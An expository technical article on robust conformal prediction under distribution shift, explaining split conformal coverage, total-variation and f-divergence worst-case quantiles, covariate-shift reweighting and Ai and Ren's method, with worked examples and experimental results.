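# Robust conformal prediction under distribution shift: worst-case and time-averaged guarantees

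## What conformal prediction promises and how a shift breaks it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for quantifying the uncertainty in a model's predictions. It replaces the model's single answer, such as a figure for tomorrow's electricity demand or the diagnosis that best fits a scan, with a prediction set, which is a range of numbers or a list of labels meant to contain the true answer. The user chooses a miscoverage level α, the miss rate they will accept, and the method produces sets whose coverage (the probability that a set contains the true answer) is at least 1 − α. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the approach in the 1990s. Much of its appeal is that the guarantee holds for any model, even a very poor one, and for small samples, whatever the shape of the data distribution.

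Conformal prediction needs one assumption, roughly that the data used to calibrate the prediction sets and the data that come later have the same source. This assumption often fails in practice, for example when prices drift, a hospital starts to admit a different mix of patients, or a camera gets dirty. Robust conformal prediction is a family of methods that keep some guarantee when this happens, and nearly all of them change one step of the ordinary procedure.

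### From a model to a prediction set

The most commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which splits the labelled data in two. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes essentially the following steps.

1. Train a model f on one part of the data.
2. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that says how badly a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x. For numerical answers the usual choice is the size of the error, |y − f(x)|.
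3. Compute the score of every example in the other part, the calibration data. This gives n scores S₁, …, Sₙ.
4. Sort them and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number.
5. For a new input x, output every candidate y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With the error as the score, the set is the interval f(x) ± q. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability that the model gives to a label, and the set then contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − q. Any score gives valid coverage, but a badly chosen one gives sets too large to be useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the choice of score as the most important decision in the procedure. An older "full" version of conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate answer. It uses all the data for both training and calibration, but requires too much computation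 for most large models.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes exchangeability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines random variables as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement, because cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable but are not independent.

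Let Sₙ₊₁ be the still unknown score of the true answer for the new input. Because the model was trained on separate data, the score is a fixed function of the example, so exchangeable examples give exchangeable scores. Suppose there are no ties. Then, when Sₙ₊₁ is ranked with the n calibration scores from smallest to largest, it has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, which means its rank is k or lower. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of the rounding in step 4.

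With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, 90 of which lead to coverage, so the coverage is exactly 90%. In general, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties, and ties can only increase it. With fewer than nine calibration examples, k exceeds n, and the only valid set at this level is the set of all possible answers.

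The argument does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model produces large scores, which lead to a large threshold and wide prediction sets, but the ranks of the scores have the same distribution.

### What the probability averages over

The 90% coverage is an average over both the draw of the calibration data and the draw of the test example. A user who calibrates once and keeps that threshold for a year gets the coverage of that particular threshold, which may be above or below 90%. For continuous scores and independent draws, this coverage has a standard deviation across calibration samples of about three percentage points with 99 calibration examples and about one with 999. Clarke and Stellato (2026) use conformal prediction to decide when a solver may stop its search. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, they prove a separate result for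 a fixed calibration set, in which the success probability may fall short of 1 − α by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration examples.

Averaging over test examples matters more, because the guarantee is for marginal coverage, not coverage for any particular input or group. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients are adults and 10% are children. If the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of adults and 45% of children, the average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. A 90% guarantee therefore holds even though the sets miss the true diagnosis for more than half of the children.

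Ideally, coverage would instead be conditional, meaning 90% at every input. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier proofs that any method which achieves this for every data distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at every input whose individual probability is zero. When inputs are continuous, that means every input. Inputs with positive probability are exempt because they keep recurring, which provides enough examples to calibrate each one separately.

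The hospital example also shows how a gap between marginal and conditional coverage becomes a problem under distribution shift. If the same system moves to a clinic where half of the patients are children, its marginal coverage falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%, even though coverage within each age group stays the same.

### How a shift breaks the guarantee

A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the calibration and test data. Under a shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank, so the proof fails at the step that assumes equally likely ranks.

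A shift can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the calibration set is large enough to give the ideal 90% interval, f(x) ± 1.645σ. If the standard deviation then doubles, the interval extends only 0.82 new standard deviations on either side and covers about 59% of the answers. The miss rate rises from 10% to 41%, but the intervals look the same. If the standard deviation halved instead, coverage would rise to 99.9%, and the intervals would be twice as wide as necessary.

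Coverage losses on real data tend to be milder, though not negligible. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) ran full conformal prediction with a 90% target on two and a half years of Australian electricity records and found coverage of 85.2%. The shortfall was concentrated in a long middle stretch where the quantity to predict was noisier. When they shuffled the records into random order, which restores exchangeability, coverage rose to 89.9%, so the time order caused the loss. In another test, they calibrated on counties in the US Eastern time zone, predicted changes in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 in the rest of the country, and found coverage of 74.3%.

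Data can change in several ways, which need different remedies. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. The clinic with more children is an example, provided that a child with given symptoms is as likely to have a given disease in both places. In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change but the inputs that go with each answer are distributed as before. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but influenza patients have the usual symptoms. The relation between input and answer can also change, so that the same symptoms now point to another disease or, as in the example of the doubled errors, the answers scatter more widely around the same prediction. Finally, sensor noise or deliberate tampering can slightly alter the inputs while the true answer stays the same. We can detect a covariate shift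 from unlabelled test inputs, but we need true answers to detect a change in the relation between input and answer, and this limits much of what follows.

### A bound on the lost coverage

The simplest bound on how much a shift can reduce coverage uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here P is the distribution of the calibration scores, Q is the distribution of the test score, and TV(P, Q) is the distance between them. We assume that the calibration scores are independent draws from P and that the test example is independent of them.

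Fix the calibration data for a moment, so that q is just a number. "The score is at most q" is then an event, and its probabilities under the two distributions can differ by no more than the total variation distance:

Q(S ≤ q) ≥ P(S ≤ q) − TV(P, Q).

Average both sides over the draw of the calibration data. The left side becomes the coverage on the shifted data. The first term on the right becomes the coverage without a shift, which by the rank argument is at least 1 − α. Hence

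coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

When the standard deviation of normal errors doubles, the total variation distance between the score distributions is about 0.32, and the bound guarantees 58% coverage, close to the actual 59%. When the standard deviation halves, the distance is again 0.32 and the bound again guarantees 58%, but actual coverage is 99.9%. Total variation distance doesn't distinguish shifts that raise scores from shifts that lower them. It also depends on how much probability moves rather than how far the scores move, so it can be large even if every score changes only slightly. The bound adds this distance to the permitted miss rate, which matters most when α is small. With α = 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, the permitted miss rate rises from 1% to 6%.

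The distance is between distributions of scores, which are single numbers, and it never exceeds the distance between the distributions of the full data. A drift in features that the model ignores may change neither the distribution of scores nor the coverage.

Barber and colleagues prove a general version that needs no independence and no common calibration distribution. Their method gives each calibration example i a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new example a weight of 1; it then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a weighted quantile of the scores. The coverage lost is at most

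Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)),

where w̃ᵢ is the rescaled weight, Z is the whole sequence of examples with the new one at the end, Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new one swapped, and R turns a sequence into its scores. If the examples are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between example i and the new example. That factor of two makes the result looser than the simple bound in the simple setting, and it is the price of covering gradual drift and dependence over time.

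The weights are useful when old data are less reliable than new data. Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation with each time step, and the user multiplies the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. The loss of coverage is then at most 200ε, or two percentage points if ε is 0.0001. After a sudden break, the bound on the loss is 0.99^k, where k is the number of steps since the break. This is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300. On the electricity data, these weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When the model also gave recent data more weight in training, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the original ones. Part of the original shortfall in coverage may therefore have come from an out-of-date model rather than from calibration.

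Still, the usefulness of such a bound depends on how well the user knows the distances in it, and usually nobody can compute them. The weights are based on the assumption that recent data resemble the present.

### Reweighting when the shift is known

Someone who knows exactly how the inputs have shifted can do better and recover the full 1 − α. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to do this for covariate shift. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, the density of the input x in the test data divided by its density in the calibration data. In the hospital example children go from 10% to 50% of patients, so w is 5 for a child and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for an adult. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the n + 1 scores the same weight, 1/(n + 1). The reweighted method gives calibration score i the weight

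w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

and assigns the remaining weight, which belongs to the new input x, to a score of infinity, since its true score is unknown. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of this weighted collection.

The proof extends the rank argument to unequal probabilities. If we see all n + 1 examples without knowing which one is the test example, each is equally likely to be it under exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the probability that an example is the test one is proportional to its likelihood ratio w, and the weights are exactly these probabilities. Any constant factor in w cancels, so only the relative sizes of the ratios matter.

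Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb estimates it as (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 36 instead of 100 for 90 adults and 10 children. As a result, the threshold and its coverage vary more from one calibration sample to another.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with 5,000 random splits and a 90% target. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test points. When they resampled the test points to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting by the true likelihood ratio raised it to 90.8%, and weighting by ratios estimated with a classifier trained to tell calibration inputs from test inputs gave 91.0%. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. There were five input variables, the experimenters had designed the shift themselves, and one of the two classifiers,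 logistic regression, had exactly the right form to recover it. The other, a random forest, sometimes estimated the probability that an input came from the test data as exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so they had to clip its estimates.

Outside such experiments the ratio is seldom known. Estimating it requires many unlabelled inputs from the test distribution before the predictions are due, and for images or text it means estimating the ratio of two densities in a high-dimensional space. Every kind of input that occurs in the test data must also occur in the calibration data, or no finite weight can represent it. Theoretical work mostly assumes that the ratio is known, and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) does so too. A wrong ratio voids the guarantee, and Barber and colleagues point out that this happens even when the data have not shifted.

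Weighting can also handle other shifts in principle. Under label shift the weights depend on the answer instead of the input, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove coverage for any known ratio between the new and old joint distributions of inputs and answers. But if the relation between input and answer has changed, estimating that ratio requires labelled data from the new distribution, and a user with plenty of it could recalibrate instead.

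A user who doesn't know what the shift is has two remaining strategies. The first is to assume only a limit on the shift's size and set the threshold high enough for every shift within that limit, which makes the sets larger. The second is to assume no limit and adjust the sets over time, enlarging them after a miss and shrinking them a little after each success. This requires the user to learn the true answers after making the predictions.

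## Guarding against every shift within a divergence ball

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Robust Validation* (2020; journal version 2024) that split conformal prediction can guard against every shift up to a chosen size if the user takes a higher-ranked calibration score as the threshold. The model and the score stay the same. Coverage then stays at or above 1 − α for any shift within that size, whether the inputs, the answers or the relation between them changed.

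The method needs a way to measure shifts. It guarantees coverage for every test distribution within a distance ρ of the calibration distribution. This "ball" of distributions is its ambiguity set, and the radius ρ is the shift budget, which the user chooses.

### Measuring the size of a shift

Let P₀ be the distribution of the calibration data, P the distribution of the test data, and r the likelihood ratio between them, so that r = 2 for examples that are twice as common in the test data. An f-divergence puts a penalty f on this ratio and averages it over the calibration distribution:

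D(P‖P₀) = E₀[f(r)].

Here E₀ is the average under P₀, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Without a shift, r equals 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Setting f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large ratios heavily. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance from the previous section.

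In the hospital example, the likelihood ratios are 5 for children and 0.56 for adults, so the chi-squared divergence is ½ × (0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × 0.44²), or about 0.89. If a model's errors are normal, the divergence is 0.011 when their standard deviation grows by 10% and 0.057 when it grows by 20%. Beyond about 41%, the chi-squared divergence is infinite because the likelihood ratio grows too quickly in the tails. The shift in the previous section, which doubles the standard deviation, therefore lies outside every chi-squared ball, however large, although its Kullback–Leibler divergence is finite, at 0.81.

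### From examples to scores

An image classifier's inputs have thousands of dimensions, so it is infeasible to search through every way their distribution might change. But coverage depends only on the scores, which are one-dimensional. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to data from two distributions cannot increase any f-divergence between them, just as it cannot increase their total variation distance.

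Many examples can have the same score, and that score's likelihood ratio is the average of theirs. Because f is convex, f of an average is at most the average of f, so grouping examples by score cannot increase the total penalty.

So if the examples have shifted by at most ρ, the scores have too, and it is enough to guard against every score distribution within ρ of the original. Considering only the scores does not make the worst case any worse, because every score distribution in the ball can occur. Reweighting each example by the likelihood ratio of its score produces the shifted score distribution, and the resulting shift of the inputs and answers has the same divergence.

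### Deriving the worst-case quantile

The worst-case quantile is the largest value that the 1 − α quantile of the scores takes over the ball. It is the lowest threshold that gives 1 − α coverage for every distribution in the ball. Finding it requires optimising over infinitely many distributions, which Cauchois and colleagues reduced to a problem with one unknown number.

Fix a threshold q, and let β be the share of calibration scores at or below it. Let z be the share of test scores at or below q, which is the coverage after the shift. How small can z be? Sort the scores into two groups, "at most q" and "above q". This sorting is again a function of the data, so the divergence between the grouped distributions is at most ρ:

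β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

The worst-case coverage of the threshold q is the smallest z that satisfies this inequality, written g(β). One distribution in the ball has exactly this coverage. Its density is the density of the calibration scores multiplied by z/β below q and by (1 − z)/(1 − β) above q, with z = g(β). The likelihood ratio takes only these two values, so the divergence equals the left side of the inequality.

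We want g(β) to be at least 1 − α. Since g is increasing wherever it is positive, β must be at least g⁻¹(1 − α). The lowest suitable threshold is therefore an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, at level g⁻¹(1 − α) instead of 1 − α. That level depends on f, ρ and α, but not on the model, the score or the data, and binary search can find it almost instantly.

### What a budget costs

For the chi-squared divergence, the left side of the inequality simplifies to (β − z)²/(2β(1 − β)), which gives

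g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. (The 2020 preprint prints this formula beside f(t) = (t − 1)², but it is correct only with the factor ½.) Suppose the target is 90% and ρ is 0.05. At β = 0.961, the square root is 0.061 and g(β) is 0.90, so the threshold is the 96.1% quantile. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets, with the extra width that the higher threshold adds to an interval when the errors are normal.

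| Budget ρ | Level of the threshold | Extra interval width | Fewest calibration examples | Worst-case coverage of ordinary 90% sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | none | 9 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 12% | 15 | 85.8% |
| 0.05 | 96.1% | 26% | 25 | 80.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 60% | 118 | 60% |

As the last column shows, a shift of only ρ = 0.01 can lower the coverage of ordinary sets by more than four percentage points if it falls on the worst examples. Increasing the spread of normally distributed errors by 10% produces a shift of about this size. The loss grows with the square root of ρ, so each equal increase in ρ lowers coverage by less than the one before.

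The extra width depends on the tails of the error distribution. For normal errors, which have thin tails, moving from the 90% to the 99.2% quantile widens the interval by 60%. With heavy-tailed errors, the same change in level can multiply the width several times. A classifier's prediction sets may hardly grow if the model is confident and mostly right, but they may include most of the labels if a few percent of its errors are extreme.

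### Finite samples and larger shifts

With n calibration scores, the corrected procedure takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) times the new level, rounded up. With 999 scores and a 90% target, k rises from 900 for ordinary conformal prediction to 935, 962 and 992 for the three budgets in the table. Cauchois and colleagues prove that coverage is then at least 1 − α if the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution, the test score is independent of them, and its distribution diverges from theirs by at most ρ.

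The proof starts from the rank argument, which shows that the calibration distribution puts, on average, probability of at least k/(n + 1) at or below the threshold. For a given calibration sample, coverage after the shift is at least g of that probability. Because g is convex, the average of g is at least g of the average, which gives 1 − α. The guarantee is therefore still an average over calibration samples. If the user takes the plain quantile without the correction, coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most a constant divided by n + 1. For a budget of 0.05 and a 90% target, the constant is about 1.7, so the shortfall with 999 examples is less than 0.2 percentage points.

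If the true divergence is larger than the budget, a weaker guarantee still holds. Coverage is at least g evaluated at the same level, with the true divergence in place of ρ. With a budget of 0.05 and a large calibration set, coverage is at least 87.5% under a true shift of 0.1 and at least 76.8% under a true shift of 0.5. Coverage of ordinary sets could fall to 76.6% and 60% under the same shifts. The weaker guarantee requires a finite divergence, and the chi-squared divergence is infinite for any test distribution that puts probability where the calibration distribution has none, such as on a type of input that never occurred before.

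### Total variation and the choice of divergence

With the total variation distance, the same derivation gives the closed form g(β) = max(0, β − ρ), which *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning for robots, uses to adjust its thresholds. The threshold's level becomes 1 − α + ρ because, by the previous section's bound, a shift can reduce coverage by up to ρ. Clarke and Stellato prove a matching loss of ρ for their solver's stopping rule and for their result about a fixed calibration set.

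If the budget ρ is α or more, the level reaches 100% and the set must include every possible answer. This happens because a test distribution in the ball may put probability ρ on scores higher than any the calibration distribution can produce, so no finite threshold can guarantee coverage. Cauchois and colleagues avoid this by requiring f(t)/t to grow without limit as t grows, which holds for the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences but not for total variation. Under their condition, the level stays below 100% for every finite budget, though it may require a very large calibration set.

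Total variation is nevertheless the better choice for some shifts. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) describes a test distribution that is mostly the same as the calibration distribution but draws a fixed share of its inputs from one small region. As the region shrinks, the total variation distance hardly changes, but the largest likelihood ratio grows without bound. If 5% of the test inputs come from a region that held 0.1% of the calibration data, the total variation distance is 0.05 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.25. A 90% target then requires a level of 95% with total variation and 99.6% with chi-squared.

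The ranking reverses when a shift is mild but widespread and the user wants few misses. If the standard deviation of normal errors grows by 10%, intervals must be 10% wider to keep their coverage. With budgets that exactly fit this shift, chi-squared widens them by 13% and total variation by 17% at a 90% target, and by 14% and 47% at a 95% target. At 99%, chi-squared widens them by 17%, but the total variation distance of 0.046 exceeds α, so the total variation set is useless. The choice of f is therefore an assumption about which kind of shift is likely, and it can matter as much as the choice of ρ.

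### Choosing the budget from calibration data

None of this helps a user who doesn't know what ρ should be. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating it from differences within the calibration data. They reason that calibration data usually contain groups on which the model does worse, and that future data might consist largely of such a group. If the sets cover 1 − α of every large enough group, they also cover 1 − α of any mixture of these groups. Cauchois and colleagues call the approach a heuristic.

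The first procedure samples directions in the space of inputs.

1. Draw many random directions. One of the experiments used 5,000.
2. For each direction, consider all "slabs", meaning the inputs between two parallel planes at right angles to it, that hold at least a fraction δ of the calibration examples. Find the lowest threshold that gives coverage of 1 − α within every such slab.
3. Choose a threshold that is high enough for a large share of the directions, such as 95%.
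4. Find the budget ρ whose worst-case quantile equals this threshold.

When no two calibration scores are equal, step 4 leaves the prediction sets unchanged, whether the user keeps the threshold from step 3 or recomputes it from ρ. Knowing ρ lets the user state that the sets also withstand every shift of the scores up to that divergence, including shifts in the relation between input and answer.

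A separate theorem guarantees that, with high probability, this procedure's sets achieve nearly 1 − α coverage on all slabs of size δ for nearly the chosen share of directions, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The guarantee applies only to covariate shifts that restrict the inputs to part of their old range, and it does not cover the remaining directions. Checking every direction would be safer, but it requires minimising a non-convex function, which is impractical with many input variables.

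The second procedure estimates the worst direction instead of sampling directions. It splits the calibration data in half and fits a linear regression of the score on the inputs in the first half. The fitted coefficients point in the direction in which the scores rise fastest. In the second half, it finds the lowest threshold that covers every sufficiently large slab along this direction, and converts that threshold into ρ. This takes one regression instead of thousands of searches, but it relies on a much stronger assumption. The whole distribution of scores must move upwards along a single direction, and no other direction may select an equally large group with worse scores. Cauchois and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong, but show that it holds when the inputs are normal and the noise grows along one direction. In general, regression may not find the worst direction.

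Both procedures measure how much the scores vary rather than how much the inputs vary, which avoids setting the threshold much higher than necessary. Restricting the inputs to a region that held a third of their original probability gives a chi-squared divergence of 1, whatever the model. A user who set ρ = 1 for that reason would need the 99.5% quantile for a 90% target. But if the model's errors are about the same everywhere, a threshold only slightly above the ordinary one is enough, and both procedures select such a threshold.

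However, they can't detect what isn't in the calibration data. If every calibration example comes from one hospital, slabs of its patients can show how the scores vary with age but not how they would change with another hospital's scanner. Having to choose δ also replaces one unknown with another. A smaller δ protects smaller groups but widens the sets and leaves fewer examples for estimating each group's coverage. *Robust Validation* closes by calling the choice of the right level of robustness perhaps its most glaring open question.

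### Tests on regression data and images

The first real-data experiment in *Robust Validation* used nine regression data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). It split each data set into thirds for training, calibration and testing, and repeated this 50 times with a 95% coverage target. It then reweighted the test examples to favour one end of the direction in which the inputs vary most. Ordinary conformal sets often covered less than 95%, sometimes far less, even when the reweighting was slight.

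The robust sets used a fixed ρ of 0.01, which raises the level for a 95% target to about 97%. On five data sets (abalone, delta ailerons, kinematics, puma and airfoil), their average coverage was consistently above the target, where the ordinary sets had failed. They also kept their coverage on the ailerons data. Results were weaker on a banking data set and two housing data sets, for which the authors report larger shifts.

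The experimenters chose the budget after seeing the shifts, setting it to roughly the median divergence they measured between the original and the reweighted data. The experiment therefore tests the worst-case quantile but not the procedures for choosing ρ. The divergences on the five successful data sets were 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 3.65, all above the budget, so the theory did not guarantee 95% coverage there. Coverage probably held because the scores shifted less than the inputs, or did not shift in the worst possible way. In either case, a budget that matched the measured shift of the inputs would have been too large.

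One simulation with ten input variables shifted the mean of one variable by two standard deviations and varied how wrong the model was. When the model was correct, its errors did not depend on the inputs, so the shift was harmless and the robust sets were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. As the model got worse, the coverage of the ordinary sets dropped sharply, while the robust sets, with a budget from the sampling procedure, kept their coverage over a fairly wide range of wrong models.

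The most informative tests used unintended shifts. Other researchers had built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, by following the original instructions as closely as possible, but classifiers still made noticeably more errors on the new images. Cauchois and colleagues trained a neural network on 70% of each original collection and calibrated on the other 30%. Ordinary conformal sets had coverage of 0.88 on the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 0.95, and 0.80 on the new ImageNet images, known as ImageNetV2, against a target of 0.90.

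The robust sets had higher coverage than ordinary ones in both cases and on a third collection of handwritten digits. This held for both procedures for choosing ρ, and for a variant of the second that uses a classifier to separate high scores from low ones. The paper plots the robust coverage and set sizes but does not tabulate them, and it describes the robust sets as "not substantially larger" than ordinary ones. The agreement between the procedures is encouraging, because the new images presumably did not come from a slab of the old ones.

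The formula for g also gives a rough idea of how large these natural shifts were. If coverage would have been exactly 1 − α without a shift but falls to c, the chi-squared divergence of the scores must be at least (1 − α − c)²/(2α(1 − α)). This lower bound is 0.052 for the CIFAR-10 images and 0.056 for ImageNetV2. For the US county votes in the previous section, where coverage was 74.3% instead of 90%, it is about 0.14. A budget of 0.01 would have been too small for all three. The calculation needs labelled test data, so it comes too late to set the budget for the same data set, but a user with labelled data from several past shifts could use it to choose a budget for the next one.

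### Are the sets too pessimistic?

Critics of worst-case methods object that the sets are too large when the worst case does not occur. For divergence balls, we can calculate the excess coverage. Without a shift, coverage equals the level of the threshold. A user who asks for 90% coverage and sets ρ to 0.05 gets 96.1%, so the miss rate is 3.9% instead of 10%. With ρ at 0.5, the miss rate is 0.8%. The lower miss rate requires larger sets for every prediction, including those made before any shift occurs.

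Defenders of the worst-case threshold can reply that lowering it would break the guarantee, because the derivation gives a distribution in the ball for which coverage is exactly 90%. With a budget of 0.05, this distribution makes the 3.9% of examples with the highest scores about 2.6 times as common and all other examples about 6% rarer. Anyone who wants smaller prediction sets therefore has to argue that such a distribution won't occur.

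That argument is often plausible. The worst distribution concentrates on the examples where the model errs most, and there is no particular reason to expect changes in weather, patients or cameras to do the same. In the hospital example, a ball just large enough to contain the shift also contains shifts that would reduce ordinary coverage to 50%. Actual coverage fell to 70%, because the shift brought in many children whom the sets covered as well as those they missed. The ball also contains shifts that make prediction easier.

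How much this matters depends on the size of the shift. When the spread of normal errors grows by 20%, a chi-squared budget that exactly fits the shift widens the intervals by 27%, modestly more than the 20% they need. When the spread doubles, only a Kullback–Leibler ball works. The quantile level is then 99.9988%, and the intervals become about 2.7 times as wide, although doubling their width would be enough. Estimating such an extreme quantile also requires more than 82,000 calibration examples.

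Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) compare a worst-case bound with measured coverage in *C-GRPO*, which uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a language model should generate for each question during training. They calibrated the thresholds on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with a target of 88% coverage, and did not widen them for robustness. They then measured coverage on three other collections. The worst-case lower bound on coverage is the target minus the estimated total variation distance and a small term for the sample size.

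| Test questions | Estimated total variation distance | Lower bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, same source | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage stayed above the bound each time, by nearly 12 percentage points on the science questions. Fayyazi and colleagues take this as a sign that their thresholds are robust in practice. But the miss rate on the science questions was almost 30% instead of 12%, and on all three new collections the loss of coverage was between 60% and 75% of the maximum possible under the bound, so the bound was a fair guide to the size of the loss. These results are a weak test of the theory, though, because they rely on distances estimated from a few features of the questions, such as how often the model solved them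 and how much their wording overlapped with the calibration questions. The true distances could be larger or smaller.

Based on the same figures, a user who wanted to keep 88% coverage would have needed a total variation budget of 0.15 for MATH-500 and 0.29 for the science questions. Both exceed the permitted miss rate of 0.12, so the robust sets would have had to include every possible answer. The bound predicts the loss of coverage reasonably well here but offers no usable way to prevent it.

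A worst-case set can also fall short of its target coverage, because the guarantee holds only for shifts within the budget. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated on clean images and tested on increasingly corrupted ones, using budgets that limit how far the scores move instead of a divergence. The robust methods had higher coverage than ordinary conformal prediction, but under severe corruption any fixed budget eventually became too small, and a larger budget produced larger sets. Divergence balls have the same trade-off between protection against severe shifts and set size.

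Much of the pessimism comes from using a single number for every kind of change. A user with thousands of unlabelled inputs from the new source may know quite precisely how the inputs have shifted, but a single divergence ball treats that shift as just as uncertain as an unknown change in the labels.

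## Separating a shift in inputs from a shift in outcomes

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) therefore treats the two kinds of shift separately. It reweights the calibration scores to correct for the shift in inputs, then takes the worst case only over changes in the relation between input and answer.

### The cost of a single ball

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the total shift is the sum of two parts:

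D(Q‖P) = D(Q_X‖P_X) + average over test inputs x of D(Q_{Y|x}‖P_{Y|x}).

Here P and Q are the calibration and test distributions, the subscript X marks the distribution of inputs, and Y|x marks the distribution of answers at input x. A single ball that contains the test distribution must have a radius at least as large as this sum. In the hospital example, where children go from 10% to 50% of patients, the shift in inputs alone adds 0.51 to the sum.

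A ball with this radius also contains distributions in which the inputs haven't changed and the relation between input and answer has changed by the full 0.51. The unlabelled inputs rule these distributions out, but the threshold still has to protect against them.

### Reweight first, then take the worst case

Ai and Ren's method, weighted robust conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Split the labelled data, train the model on one half and compute the scores of the other half.
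2. Split the test inputs in two as well. Train a classifier to tell one half of them from the inputs in the model's training data. If it gives an input probability p of being a test input, the estimated likelihood ratio is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels.
3. Use these ratios to weight the calibration scores when predicting for the other half of the test inputs. Then swap the halves.
4. Choose a budget ρ for the change in the relation between input and answer, and take the weighted quantile at the level g⁻¹(1 − α), where g is the worst-case coverage function from the previous section.

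With ρ = 0, this is the reweighting method of Tibshirani and colleagues. With equal weights, it is the method of Cauchois and colleagues.

If the likelihood ratio is known and the relation at every input has changed by at most ρ, coverage is at least 1 − α, however far the inputs have shifted. The proof applies the earlier worst-case bound at each input separately. Coverage at x is at least g of what it would have been under the old relation, and because g is convex, the bound survives averaging over the test inputs. In effect, the method moves the centre of the ball to a population with the new inputs and the old relation. It follows that the divergence only needs to be at most ρ on average over the test inputs. Total variation again requires a budget no larger than α. (The paper allows up to 2α, which doesn't fit its own definition of the distance.)

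Estimating the ratio weakens the guarantee, because the estimated ratio implies an input distribution that may differ from the real one. The guaranteed coverage falls by the total variation distance between the two distributions, multiplied by the slope of g at the chosen level.

Estimating the ratio is hard when there are many input variables, so Ai and Ren also offer a variant that adds a second model. This model predicts, at each input, the probability that the score falls below a given threshold. The variant averages these predictions over the test inputs and uses the weighted calibration scores only to correct the average. The loss of coverage depends on the product of the two models' errors, plus a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so the loss can be small even when one model is mediocre, if the other is good.

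### An example with mostly shifted inputs

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of one day for adults and two days for children. At the new clinic, half of the patients are children, and the standard deviation is 10% larger in both age groups. The wider errors add just under 0.01 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the inputs account for 98% of the divergence. The table shows the intervals for a 90% target and a large calibration set.

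| Method | Interval around the prediction | Coverage at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | ±1.8 days | 74% |
| Reweighting only | ±2.6 days | 87% |
| Reweighting with a budget of 0.01 | ±3.1 days | 92% |
| Single ball with a budget of 0.52 | ±6.1 days | 99.7% |

Separating the two kinds of shift halves the width of the interval and requires fewer calibration examples. The single ball uses the 99.98% quantile, which takes more than 4,700 examples to estimate. The separated method needs about 75 to give a finite interval for a child and fewer for an adult.

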